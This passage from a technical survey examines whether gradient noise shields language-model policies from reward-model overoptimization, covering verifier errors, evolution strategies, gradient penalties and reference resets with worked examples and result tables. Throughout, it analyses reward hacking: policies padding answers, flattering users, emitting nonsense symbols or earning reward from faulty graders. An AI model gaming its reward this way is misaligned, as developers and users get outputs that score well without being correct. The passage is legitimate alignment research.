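where $\varepsilon$ is gradient noise with mean zero. Suppose the gold gradient has length 1, the error gradient 0.5 and the noise 5. Using 100 times as many responses cuts the noise to 0.5 and leaves the error gradient at 0.5. The update becomes a more accurate estimate of the wrong direction.

Some of a reward model's errors may come from sampling error in the human comparisons. But once developers freeze the reward model, the same errors affect every policy update. The supervised theory therefore applies more directly to training the reward model than to training the policy.

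Policy gradient training can exploit errors in a reward even without gradient noise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives conditions under which exact gradient ascent raises the checker's reward while lowering correctness. Such errors also occur in real graders. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that repeatedly accept faulty programs for the same tasks, and found that nearly half of the reward from these apparent errors went to code that was actually wrong.

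Overfitting to training prompts is a separate problem from errors in the proxy reward. Suppose a policy's proxy reward is 2.0 on training prompts and 1.9 on new ones, and its gold reward on the new prompts is 0.4, with both rewards on the same scale. Overfitting explains the 0.1 drop in proxy reward, while errors in the proxy explain the 1.5 gap between proxy and gold reward on the new prompts. Gradient noise that prevented overfitting could close only the 0.1 gap.

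Some evidence suggests that overfitting to prompts can be small. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models, and the gains in gold reward were nearly identical on training and test prompts.

The closest equivalent to label noise is a reward with fresh random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems. For each group of responses, they inverted all the test results with probability $p$, making a new random choice each time the problem came up. If we ignore clipping and format penalties, this multiplies the average update by $1-2p$, much as random grading errors do.

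Plesner and colleagues evaluated the model on 90 other problems with correct test results. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a small benefit remains possible. There was no sign of a gain near the 15 points that label noise gave HaoChen and colleagues' image classifier. Plesner and colleagues did not model persistent errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

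### How noise could still act selectively

Even if the average gradient contains the same reward errors at every noise level, noise could reduce exploitation of those errors more than it reduces real improvement, either through the curvature of the reward or through the way the optimizer processes noisy gradients.

The curvature effect is the term $\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$ in the argument for protection. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived it for training losses and used it to find the best learning rate for a single update:

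$$\alpha_{\text{best}} = \frac{\alpha_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/n}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_1)}{g^\top H g}$$

Here $n$ is the batch size, $\Sigma_1$ is the noise covariance for a single example and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the best learning rate without noise. The best possible improvement per update shrinks by the same factor. When the batch size equals $B_{\text{noise}}$, each update achieves half the improvement of a noiseless one. Slower progress alone is not enough to improve the policy at a given proxy reward.

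For that, the noise must cost the reward errors more than it costs gold reward. The curvature of the proxy reward is the sum of the curvatures of $J_{\text{gold}}$ and $J_{\text{error}}$, so the noise loss splits between them. Suppose a noiseless update gains 0.010 of proxy reward, of which 0.006 is gold reward, and noise reduces the proxy gain by 0.004:

| Share of the noise loss that falls on gold reward | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Gold gain per unit of proxy gain |
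|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.010 | 0.0060 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.006 | 0.0036 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.0024 | 0.40 |

Noise increases the gold reward gained per unit of proxy reward only if the ratio of gold to proxy reward lost to noise is lower than the ratio gained without noise. Exploits must therefore be sharper than real improvements in the directions where the noise is strong.

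The sign of the curvature matters too. Li, Tai and E note that random movement improves the average value of an objective where it curves in the favourable direction. In the policy with two responses, suppose the response with probability $p$ is an exploit, and its proxy reward is higher by $D$. The curvature of the expected reward is $p(1-p)(1-2p)D$, which is positive until the exploit becomes the more likely response. With the mean reward as baseline and one sampled response per update, the noise term divided by the expected gain $\alpha g^2$ is

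$$\tfrac12\,\alpha D\,(1-2p)^3$$

Noise therefore slightly helps the exploit while the exploit is rare and slightly hinders it once it is common. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, the effect never exceeds 5% of the expected gain.

Noise from other prompts would not shrink as the policy converges on the exploit. But with a standard deviation of 0.24, as large as the example's own noise at $p = 0.1$, it would cancel the expected gain only once the policy produced the exploit about 99.7% of the time. A large network could have much sharper peaks, because one parameter affects many responses.

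Adam introduces another kind of selection. It scales each parameter's update separately, so noise can change the direction of training as well as its speed. If a parameter has true gradient $g$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average update is roughly $\alpha g/\sqrt{g^2+\sigma^2}$. Two parameters with a true gradient of 1 move at the same speed without noise, but if their noise has standard deviations of 1 and 5, their average updates are about $0.71\alpha$ and $0.20\alpha$.

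Whether this protects the policy depends on which behaviours have noisier gradients. The policy would learn an exploit more slowly if it worked on only a few prompts. But padding or flattery may earn extra reward on almost every prompt, while a difficult skill helps on only a few. Adam would then slow the learning of the skill more than the learning of the exploit.

Adam's memory of past gradients may also affect its tendency towards flat regions. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) studied Adam's two memory settings, $\beta_1$ for the average gradient and $\beta_2$ for the average squared gradient. A higher $\beta_2$ strengthens a tendency towards sharp regions when batches are large, but it can counteract that tendency when batches are small, because noise reverses the effect.

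Adam's usual settings have $\beta_2$ much closer to 1 than $\beta_1$, so reducing the noise could push a run towards sharper regions. This is the most direct theoretical support for the protection argument. Cattaneo and Shigida also recommend bringing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ closer together for large batches, which suggests a remedy that needs no noise. But they derived the result for shuffled data and tested it on language models that learned to predict text.

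Clipping can be selective too. Many training setups shorten any gradient estimate that exceeds a maximum length. In the two-response example with no baseline and $p = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.9 after the better response and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.09. A limit of 0.3 reduces the average to 0.03. If the algorithm averages 100 responses before clipping, the estimate almost never reaches the limit, and the average returns to 0.09.

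Lower variance therefore makes the policy learn from the rare response three times as fast. If exploits are rarer than real improvements, noise combined with clipping could protect against them, but it would slow learning from rare real improvements just as much.

PPO and GRPO use a different kind of clipping, which limits how much an update can change a response's probability. Plesner and colleagues show that, with this clipping, random reward errors no longer simply shorten the average update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores has a similar effect. With a 10% error rate, inverting the rewards for whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, while inverting them for individual responses gave 0.864, though the second figure comes from only two runs. Both kinds of error change a response's expected reward equally, but their effects differ after GRPO rescales the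 scores.

### Which reward errors do harm

Some protection that might seem to come from gradient noise occurs without it. Shang and colleagues analysed exact policy gradients for a simple softmax policy with a single prompt. They classified reward errors by their effect on the growth of gold reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Usually benign |
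| Wrong score for a very unlikely response | Benign |
| Low score for a mediocre response that is likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial |
| Highest score for a bad response | Can cause reward hacking |
| Middling score for a bad response that is likelier than the best one | Can slow improvement |

Unlikely responses matter little because a response's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability. In the proof, the policy barely changes even if the algorithm sees every response, so the protection doesn't depend on a finite sample missing rare exploits. The protection weakens over longer runs, because the proof requires the exploits' initial probability to shrink exponentially with the length of the run.

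Mediocre responses can stall the policy's progress. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a more common response had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy first moved towards the response worth 0.8 and stalled there. When the proxy reward gave that response −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best one. Simulations with sampled gradients showed similar trends, so gradient noise did not prevent the stalling.

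The same thing can happen in a language model. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn to follow only that one if each instruction earned half the reward, but it could learn to follow both if only responses that followed both were rewarded.

These results suggest that the most dangerous exploits are ones the initial policy already produces fairly often, such as padding or flattery. Evidence from large models is mixed. Shang and colleagues tried to predict which reward models would train the best policies. Ignoring errors on responses with below-average scores usually improved the predictions, but giving less weight to unlikely responses did not consistently help. Even the improved measures correlated below 0.4 with the gain in gold reward.

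Very unlikely responses can still matter if their scores are extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and with no gain in gold reward if gold reward is light-tailed.

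For example, suppose the probability of an error above $t$ under the reference policy is $t^{-3}$. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains at least about 1 in average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats from the reference policy. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses gives a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the errors are instead normally distributed with variance 1, a gain of 1 requires at least 0.5 nats. A KL penalty therefore does not rule out rare, extreme exploits when errors are heavy-tailed.

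The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, responses with errors above 1,000 contribute only about a millionth of a unit to the reference policy's expected reward. Exact gradient ascent would move towards them very slowly at first, and training on sampled responses would usually never draw one.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. If 1% of responses had used the best text they found, KL divergence would have risen by 13.35 nats and average reward by only 0.026.

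Light-tailed error is not enough to prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues proved that gold reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, but independence probably does not hold in practice. In one of their examples, gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy has errors only for responses with gold reward between −1 and 1, where they have mean zero and variance 4. Selecting for very high proxy reward then picks mostly responses from that range with large positive errors, so gold reward stays at about 1 or below. Reducing gradient noise would not change which responses get too high a proxy reward.

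### A preference for high entropy

The strongest proof of implicit regularization in this setting concerns policy entropy. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied a simple algorithm in which a critic estimates the value of each action and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Among the policies that maximize reward, let $\bar\pi$ be the one that spreads its probability equally over all the best actions in each situation. They proved that, with high probability, every policy $\pi_i$ in a run satisfies

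$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. The left side averages over the situations that $\bar\pi$ encounters. The bound does not grow during the run, so the policy never completely abandons any of the best actions in those situations.

This preference comes from the form of the update, not from gradient noise. The update resembles a *natural* policy gradient, which is adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's outputs. In fact, the proof requires the critic to become more accurate as runs get longer. For $t$ policy updates, the number of samples the critic needs per update is proportional to $t^2\ln t$, which is about 46,000 for each of 100 updates, ignoring constants.

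The result applies to linear models, and it offers only limited protection against exploits. If a checker gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess, a preference for high entropy could help the policy keep producing sound derivations. But if an exploit scores higher than every honest response, $\bar\pi$ always chooses an exploit, so staying close to $\bar\pi$ does not help.

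## Whether exploits of a reward model are sharp maxima

Gradient noise can hinder training from reaching exploits more than real improvements only if the exploits are sharper maxima. Suppose the expected proxy reward depends on a single parameter and has two Gaussian peaks, far apart. An honest policy is at the top of one peak, which has height 1 and standard deviation 1. An exploit is at the top of the other, which has height 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1. A method that finds the highest point ends at the exploit.

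Now smooth the reward by replacing its value at each point with the average over random shifts of standard deviation $s$. A Gaussian peak of height $h$ and width $w$ keeps its shape, but its height and width become

$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{w^2+s^2}$$

| Smoothing noise $s$ | Height of the hump | Height of the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 1.34 |
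| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The peaks are equally high when $s$ is about 0.11. With less noise than that, the exploit still wins.

Less noise is enough if the spike is narrow in many directions, because the noise in each direction lowers it by the same factor. If each peak keeps its width in ten directions, noise of 0.05 lowers the spike to 0.49 and the hump only to 0.99. A language model has billions of parameters, so small perturbations could in principle remove an exploit that depends on many of them.

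However, a tall enough spike survives. In one dimension, a spike of width 0.1 and height above 10 stays higher than the hump for any $s$, because the area under the spike is larger.

Smoothing also lets the spike attract training runs from further away. At a distance of 0.4 from its centre, the original spike has a slope of only 0.02, so it would barely affect gradient ascent. With $s = 0.2$ the slope there is 1.08, steeper than any part of the smoothed hump. A run that starts nearby would climb to the top of the spike, and the finished policy would score the full 1.5 when used without perturbations.

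### When the exploit is the hump

The labels could also be exchanged, so that the hump is an exploit such as padding, with a gold reward of 0.2, and the spike is a real skill, with a gold reward of 1.5. The original proxy reward is then highest at the skill, but the smoothed reward with $s = 0.2$ is highest at the padding. Maximizing the smoothed reward therefore yields 1.3 less gold reward than maximizing the original.

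Common exploits of a reward model are plausibly broad maxima. There are many ways to pad an answer or flatter the user, so small changes to the policy's parameters leave most of the extra reward in place. A correct derivation, by contrast, can fail if a single step changes. Whether smoothing protects against overoptimization therefore depends on which reward errors the policy can exploit.

### From flat parameters to an accurate reward

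Ackermann and colleagues make the most developed case that exploits are sharp maxima. They argue that the proxy reward is more accurate at flatter maxima.

They start from the known result that penalizing the gradient's length tends to lead training to flat maxima in parameter space. They then show that a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces pairs of similar responses with very different proxy rewards. Finally, they show that such pairs are evidence of error, because similar responses should have similar gold rewards.

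The middle step is the hardest. Suppose that moving the parameters a certain distance in any direction lowers the expected proxy reward by at most $\ell$, and that the policy's average response can shift by up to $D$ in any direction without a larger loss. The slope of the proxy reward at the average response is then at most

$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{c}{2}D + c\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$$

where $c$ limits how quickly the slope changes from one response to another and $Z$ is the random spread of responses around the average. A flatter maximum has a smaller $\ell$, which lowers the first term. The last term stays the same however flat the maximum is, so the bound is useful only if the proxy reward is fairly smooth to begin with. The bound is also weak if the parameters barely affect the response, because $D$ is then tiny.

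For the last step, suppose the gold rewards of two responses within distance $\delta$ of each other can differ by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that the policy produces two responses that close whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. The proxy's prediction loss on pairs of the policy's responses then exceeds that of the gold reward by at least

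$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and a tenth of pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

The proof assumes a Gaussian policy with fixed spread, whose responses are points in a continuous space. Language models produce discrete words, and there is no standard distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between a model's internal representations of the responses, which might capture similarity of meaning.

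The assumption about gold reward is also doubtful in mathematics. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so by most measures of distance the gold reward has a sharp peak too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Even if its assumptions hold, the argument proves only that sharp changes in the proxy reward are errors, and a proxy can also have errors without sharp changes. For example, a proxy that overrates long responses can be wrong everywhere without changing abruptly, and the bound would not detect the error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that even monitoring the gradient norm during training could be misleading near a flat but wrong maximum.

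### Penalizing the gradient

The method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an explicit version of the penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived from finite steps. It adds no noise.

The penalty works differently from smoothing, as the original spike shows. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.01 times the squared slope:

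| Distance from the spike's centre | Reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| 0.15 | 0.487 | 0.534 | −0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |

A run that climbs gradually towards the spike stops at a distance of about 0.22, because the penalized reward falls beyond that point. The penalty on the hump never exceeds 0.004, so it doesn't stop a run from climbing there. Unlike smoothing, which lowers sharp peaks, the penalty discourages steep climbs, so the top of the spike keeps its full height and a run that starts close to it stays there.

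To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes one gradient $\hat g_1$ at the current parameters, moves the parameters a short distance down the reward and computes a second gradient $\hat g_2$ there. The distance is $\eta$ times the gradient, with $\eta = 0.001$. The algorithm then returns to the original parameters and updates them with

$$(1-k)\,\hat g_1 + k\,\hat g_2, \qquad k = \gamma/\eta$$

Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the penalty applies to the length of the estimated gradient, including its noise. The average squared length of an estimate is $\lVert g\rVert^2 + V/n$, as before. At the noise levels Li, Wang and colleagues measured for 128 prompts per update, noise would account for well over nine-tenths of this average. The method therefore seems to favour policies with less noisy gradient estimates, which is the opposite of using noise as protection.

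Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The correctness reward came either from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that acted as judge and could see the right answer, or from a rule. These are the accuracies on test problems:

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
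| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The larger policy lost almost all its accuracy when trained against the judge without regularization. The gradient penalty prevented this and did better than the KL penalty, though the researchers took both penalty strengths from other experiments instead of tuning them for this one. The results for the smaller policy are averages over three runs. Slower training probably doesn't explain the gains, because the runs with the gradient penalty used a higher learning rate.

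In the unregularized run with the smaller policy, the gradient norm increased as hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but a large norm shows only that the reward is rising steeply, as it would for any behaviour that raises the reward quickly. The gradient is zero at every maximum, sharp or flat, so its norm while the reward is still rising doesn't show how sharp the maximum is where the policy settles.

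The results with rule-based rewards also suggest that the penalty acts where reward rises steeply. In the GSM8K runs, a response could earn up to 3 points for its format and 2 for a correct answer. Policies trained without regularization concentrated on the format, while those trained with the gradient penalty followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Correct formatting is easy to learn and rewarded on every prompt, but nothing suggests that it is a sharp maximum.

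In another experiment, the policies learned to follow general instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of such prompts. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the policies' responses with reference responses. The researchers tuned each method's strength and stopped each run according to its win rate during training:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
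| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

This comparison is more informative than one after a fixed number of updates because early stopping ended the other runs before they had declined far. A method that only delayed overoptimization would therefore have had little advantage. The gradient penalty still did better, so it probably led to better policies.

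The gradient penalty's advantage depends on the reward model. In three repeats of the whole procedure with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty every time. But with the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty, 42.4% to 40.2%.

### A small experiment with extra noise

In a side experiment, Ackermann and colleagues changed the gradient noise while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They drew new responses for the second gradient instead of reusing the first set, and report that this raised the variance of the gradient estimate and led to a worse policy.

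How much noise it added depends on $k$. If the two gradients have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the update is $\sqrt{(1-k)^2+k^2}$ times that of an ordinary estimate. The table combines this calculation with the win rates, as judged by the gold model:

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Relative noise with new responses | Win rate, same responses | Win rate, new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
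| 0.0003 | 0.8 | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 58.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.003 | 3.6 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 47.6% | 39.3% |

With new responses, the win rate fell steadily as the noise increased, and it was higher than with reused responses only where drawing new ones reduced the noise. The results show no sign that noise improved the policy. They are only weak evidence against protection, because each figure comes from a single run and the penalty strength changed along with the noise. At $\gamma = 0.001$, new responses added no noise by this calculation, yet the win rate was 9 points lower. Something besides variance must have mattered, perhaps that only the version with reused responses penalizes the noise.

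### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues found that replacing the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy worked much better for summarization than its effect on the objective would suggest.

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If training reaches this policy, resets the reference to it and then reaches the new optimum, the exponents add. After $k$ such rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference. A single round with penalty $\beta/k$ has the same optimum, so at convergence resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

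In actual runs, the researchers compared training at a constant penalty of 0.06 with training at a penalty of 0.3 and a reset every 200 updates. After 1,200 updates, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward, as a better policy would on the proxy-gold curve. This suggests that the path of training can affect how much a policy exploits the reward, even when the objective has the same optimum.

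The gains were large in three of four models, measured by how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary:

| Model | Constant KL penalty | With reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues credit implicit gradient regularization. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's current responses and the sharpness at the policy's parameters. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in expected proxy reward across 32 random changes to those parameters.

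This is the most direct evidence that flatness and accuracy occur together in a language model. It is still a correlation within a run, since all three quantities fell while the policy was settling after a reset. Longer intervals between resets generally gave better policies. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if each round needed more time to converge.

The researchers also tried lowering the penalty in steps so that each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. They attribute the difference between resets and stepped penalties to where the policy is held: a reset keeps it near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty still pulls it towards the original model. This effect doesn't depend on flat maxima or gradient noise.

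### Smoothing the objective and estimating its gradient

*Evolution strategies* (ES), the method in the forum discussion that moves a model towards its best-scoring perturbed copies, smooth the reward directly. At each update, the algorithm makes $N$ copies and adds random Gaussian noise of scale $s$ to the parameters of each. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the result as maximizing a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective $F$:

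$$F_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+s\epsilon)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter. If $R_i$ is the score of the copy with perturbation $\epsilon_i$, the basic estimator is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Ns}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The average of the evolution strategies gradient estimate is exactly $\nabla F_s$, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. The perturbation scale $s$ therefore determines the objective, while the number of copies $N$ affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. The average of an ordinary policy gradient estimate is the gradient of the original $F$, however noisy the estimate is.

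The difference matters in the example with a good hump and a bad spike. Using more copies lowers the variance, so the algorithm follows the smoothed reward more accurately. This can help when $s = 0.2$, because the hump is the higher peak of the smoothed reward, but it can do harm when $s = 0.05$, because the spike, which is the exploit, is higher.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that smoothing also limits the objective's curvature to $2/s^2$, even for a reward that jumps between 0 and 1. After smoothing, a reward between 0 and 1 can still change substantially over a distance of about $s$, but not over a much shorter one.

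Earlier work with small networks supports the idea that ES finds flatter solutions. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) found that ES networks trained to make a simulated humanoid walk were much more robust to parameter changes than networks trained by policy gradients on the same task. The experiment did not test whether the more robust networks exploited the reward less.

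One objection is that ES still moves towards any perturbed copy that earns a very high reward, which should make similar copies more likely in later updates. If one copy in a thousand finds an exploit, a run with 30 copies per update encounters it in only about 3% of updates, but that is still about 30 times in 1,000 updates.

Normalizing the rewards limits how far one encounter with a spike can move the model. If 29 copies receive equal rewards and one receives a higher reward, the standardized score of the high one is $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4, whether its reward is ten times or a million times larger. With a learning rate of $s/2$, the update moves the model about 9% of the way to that copy. Repeated encounters could still move the model onto a tall spike, so normalization only slows the approach.

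### Short answers and nonsense symbols

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides the best-known evidence that ES resists reward hacking. The study applied ES to all the parameters of models as large as 14 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per update.

To study reward hacking, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, with no reward for being right. Training used two prompts, a simple sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. They then evaluated the model on eight other short questions. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 updates, and the table shows averages over the runs that did not hack the reward:

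| Method | KL weight or noise scale | Conciseness reward | KL divergence | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | KL weight 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | In some runs |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | In some runs |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | None observed |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | None observed |
| ES | Noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 | None observed |
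| ES | Noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 | None observed |

With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced answers that were short but consisted of meaningless symbols. ES had no KL penalty and reached similar or higher proxy rewards without producing such answers, so slower reward optimization alone does not explain the difference.

The experiment is small, however. If each run had a one-in-four chance of hacking, eight runs would all avoid it by luck 10% of the time. With a slightly stronger KL penalty, GRPO also avoided the exploit and reached a higher reward than one of the two ES settings. The experiment had no separate gold score to measure how much correctness each policy had kept.

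Qiu and colleagues offer smoothing as one explanation. They argue that ES optimizes a whole distribution of models, and that a hacked solution usually has no other high-scoring solutions nearby. They also cite the high variance of policy gradients. GRPO samples at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol and learn from the reward. ES randomly perturbs the parameters once for each copy of the model, and each copy then always picks the most likely next token.

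If this second explanation is right, noise encourages reward hacking rather than protecting against it, even though ES otherwise looks like evidence for training with noise. Both explanations are also hard to separate from the effect of the decoding method. A copy that always picks the most likely token produces the exploit only if a perturbation makes a nonsense symbol the most likely token. A fairer test of smoothing would have the ES copies sample their responses, as GRPO does.

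The study's evidence has not grown much since. The February 2026 version has stronger reinforcement learning baselines for mathematics, but Qiu and colleagues write that they still lack direct evidence for the smoothing explanation. On their poster for a 2026 machine learning conference, they still base the claim about reward hacking on the conciseness task.

### Later comparisons and the size of the perturbations

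*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the ES code from Qiu's group on two smaller models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO was more accurate than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points, whereas Qiu's group had found ES ahead on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver makes an equation from given numbers. ES also damaged other abilities. When ES trained a model on Countdown, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the puzzle.

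In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ES and with GRPO, using no KL penalty. After training on Countdown, KL divergence on that task was lower under ES (0.21 nats) than under GRPO (0.38), in line with the conciseness experiment. But when they then trained the model on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. A low KL divergence on the training task is therefore poor evidence that ES changes a model less overall. Neither study tested for reward hacking.

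Hoy's group also measured how far the parameters moved, and the result complicates the claim that ES has low variance. If an ES run moved purely at random, the length of its total change after $T$ updates would be

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d$ the number of parameters. For their settings, this gives about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.28 and 173.00. Almost all the movement was noise, most of it in directions that had little effect on the task.

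ES can therefore give consistent results across runs even when its gradient estimates are mostly noise. In the conciseness experiment, ES both smoothed the reward more and had noisier estimates in parameter space than the method it was compared with, so the experiment can't show which difference prevented the exploit. Changing $N$ while keeping $s$ fixed would test the effect of noise separately.

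The measurements also suggest that ordinary gradient noise smooths the reward very little. It has some effect, because each update computes its gradient at parameters that earlier noise has shifted. But in the Countdown run, GRPO's total change to the model, signal and noise together, had a length of 1.00, while a single ES perturbation at the noise scale Hoy and colleagues used has a length of about 95. The smoothing effect of small perturbations grows with the square of their length, so the ES perturbation would have about 9,000 times the effect if the curvature is similar. The true difference is probably smaller, because policy-gradient noise is concentrated in directions that change the model's outputs. Even so, success with ES would provide little evidence about the effect of the much smaller perturbations in policy-gradient training.

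When Hoy and colleagues moved the parameters in a straight line from the ES solution to the GRPO solution, accuracy never dropped sharply, so the two methods did not end on separate peaks like the hump and the spike. But accuracy rose quickly along the direction in which GRPO had changed the model, then fell quickly once the parameters went past the trained solution. It changed much more gradually along the ES direction.

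The gains from GRPO in these runs were real, since the policy answered more new test questions correctly. A real improvement can therefore be sharp too, at least in the direction of training. Gradient noise would protect a policy only if exploits were even sharper than real improvements. To test this, one could compare a policy that exploits the reward model with one that doesn't, at the same proxy reward and under the same perturbations. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness only over the course of a summarization run and did not make that comparison.

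## Whether lower-variance estimators exploit reward models faster

If gradient noise protects against overoptimization, a policy trained with a lower-variance gradient estimator should exploit the reward model more than one trained with a noisier estimator. It might reach exploits in fewer updates, or have lower gold reward at the same proxy reward. Published comparisons contain plenty of evidence about speed, but very little about gold reward at equal proxy reward.

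### Image models and the slope of the reward

The fullest comparisons come from image generation. A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps, often 50. Developers can fine-tune it much as they fine-tune a language model, using a reward model that scores the finished images.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a small random choice with a known probability. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), is a policy gradient. In its simplest form, the estimate from one image is

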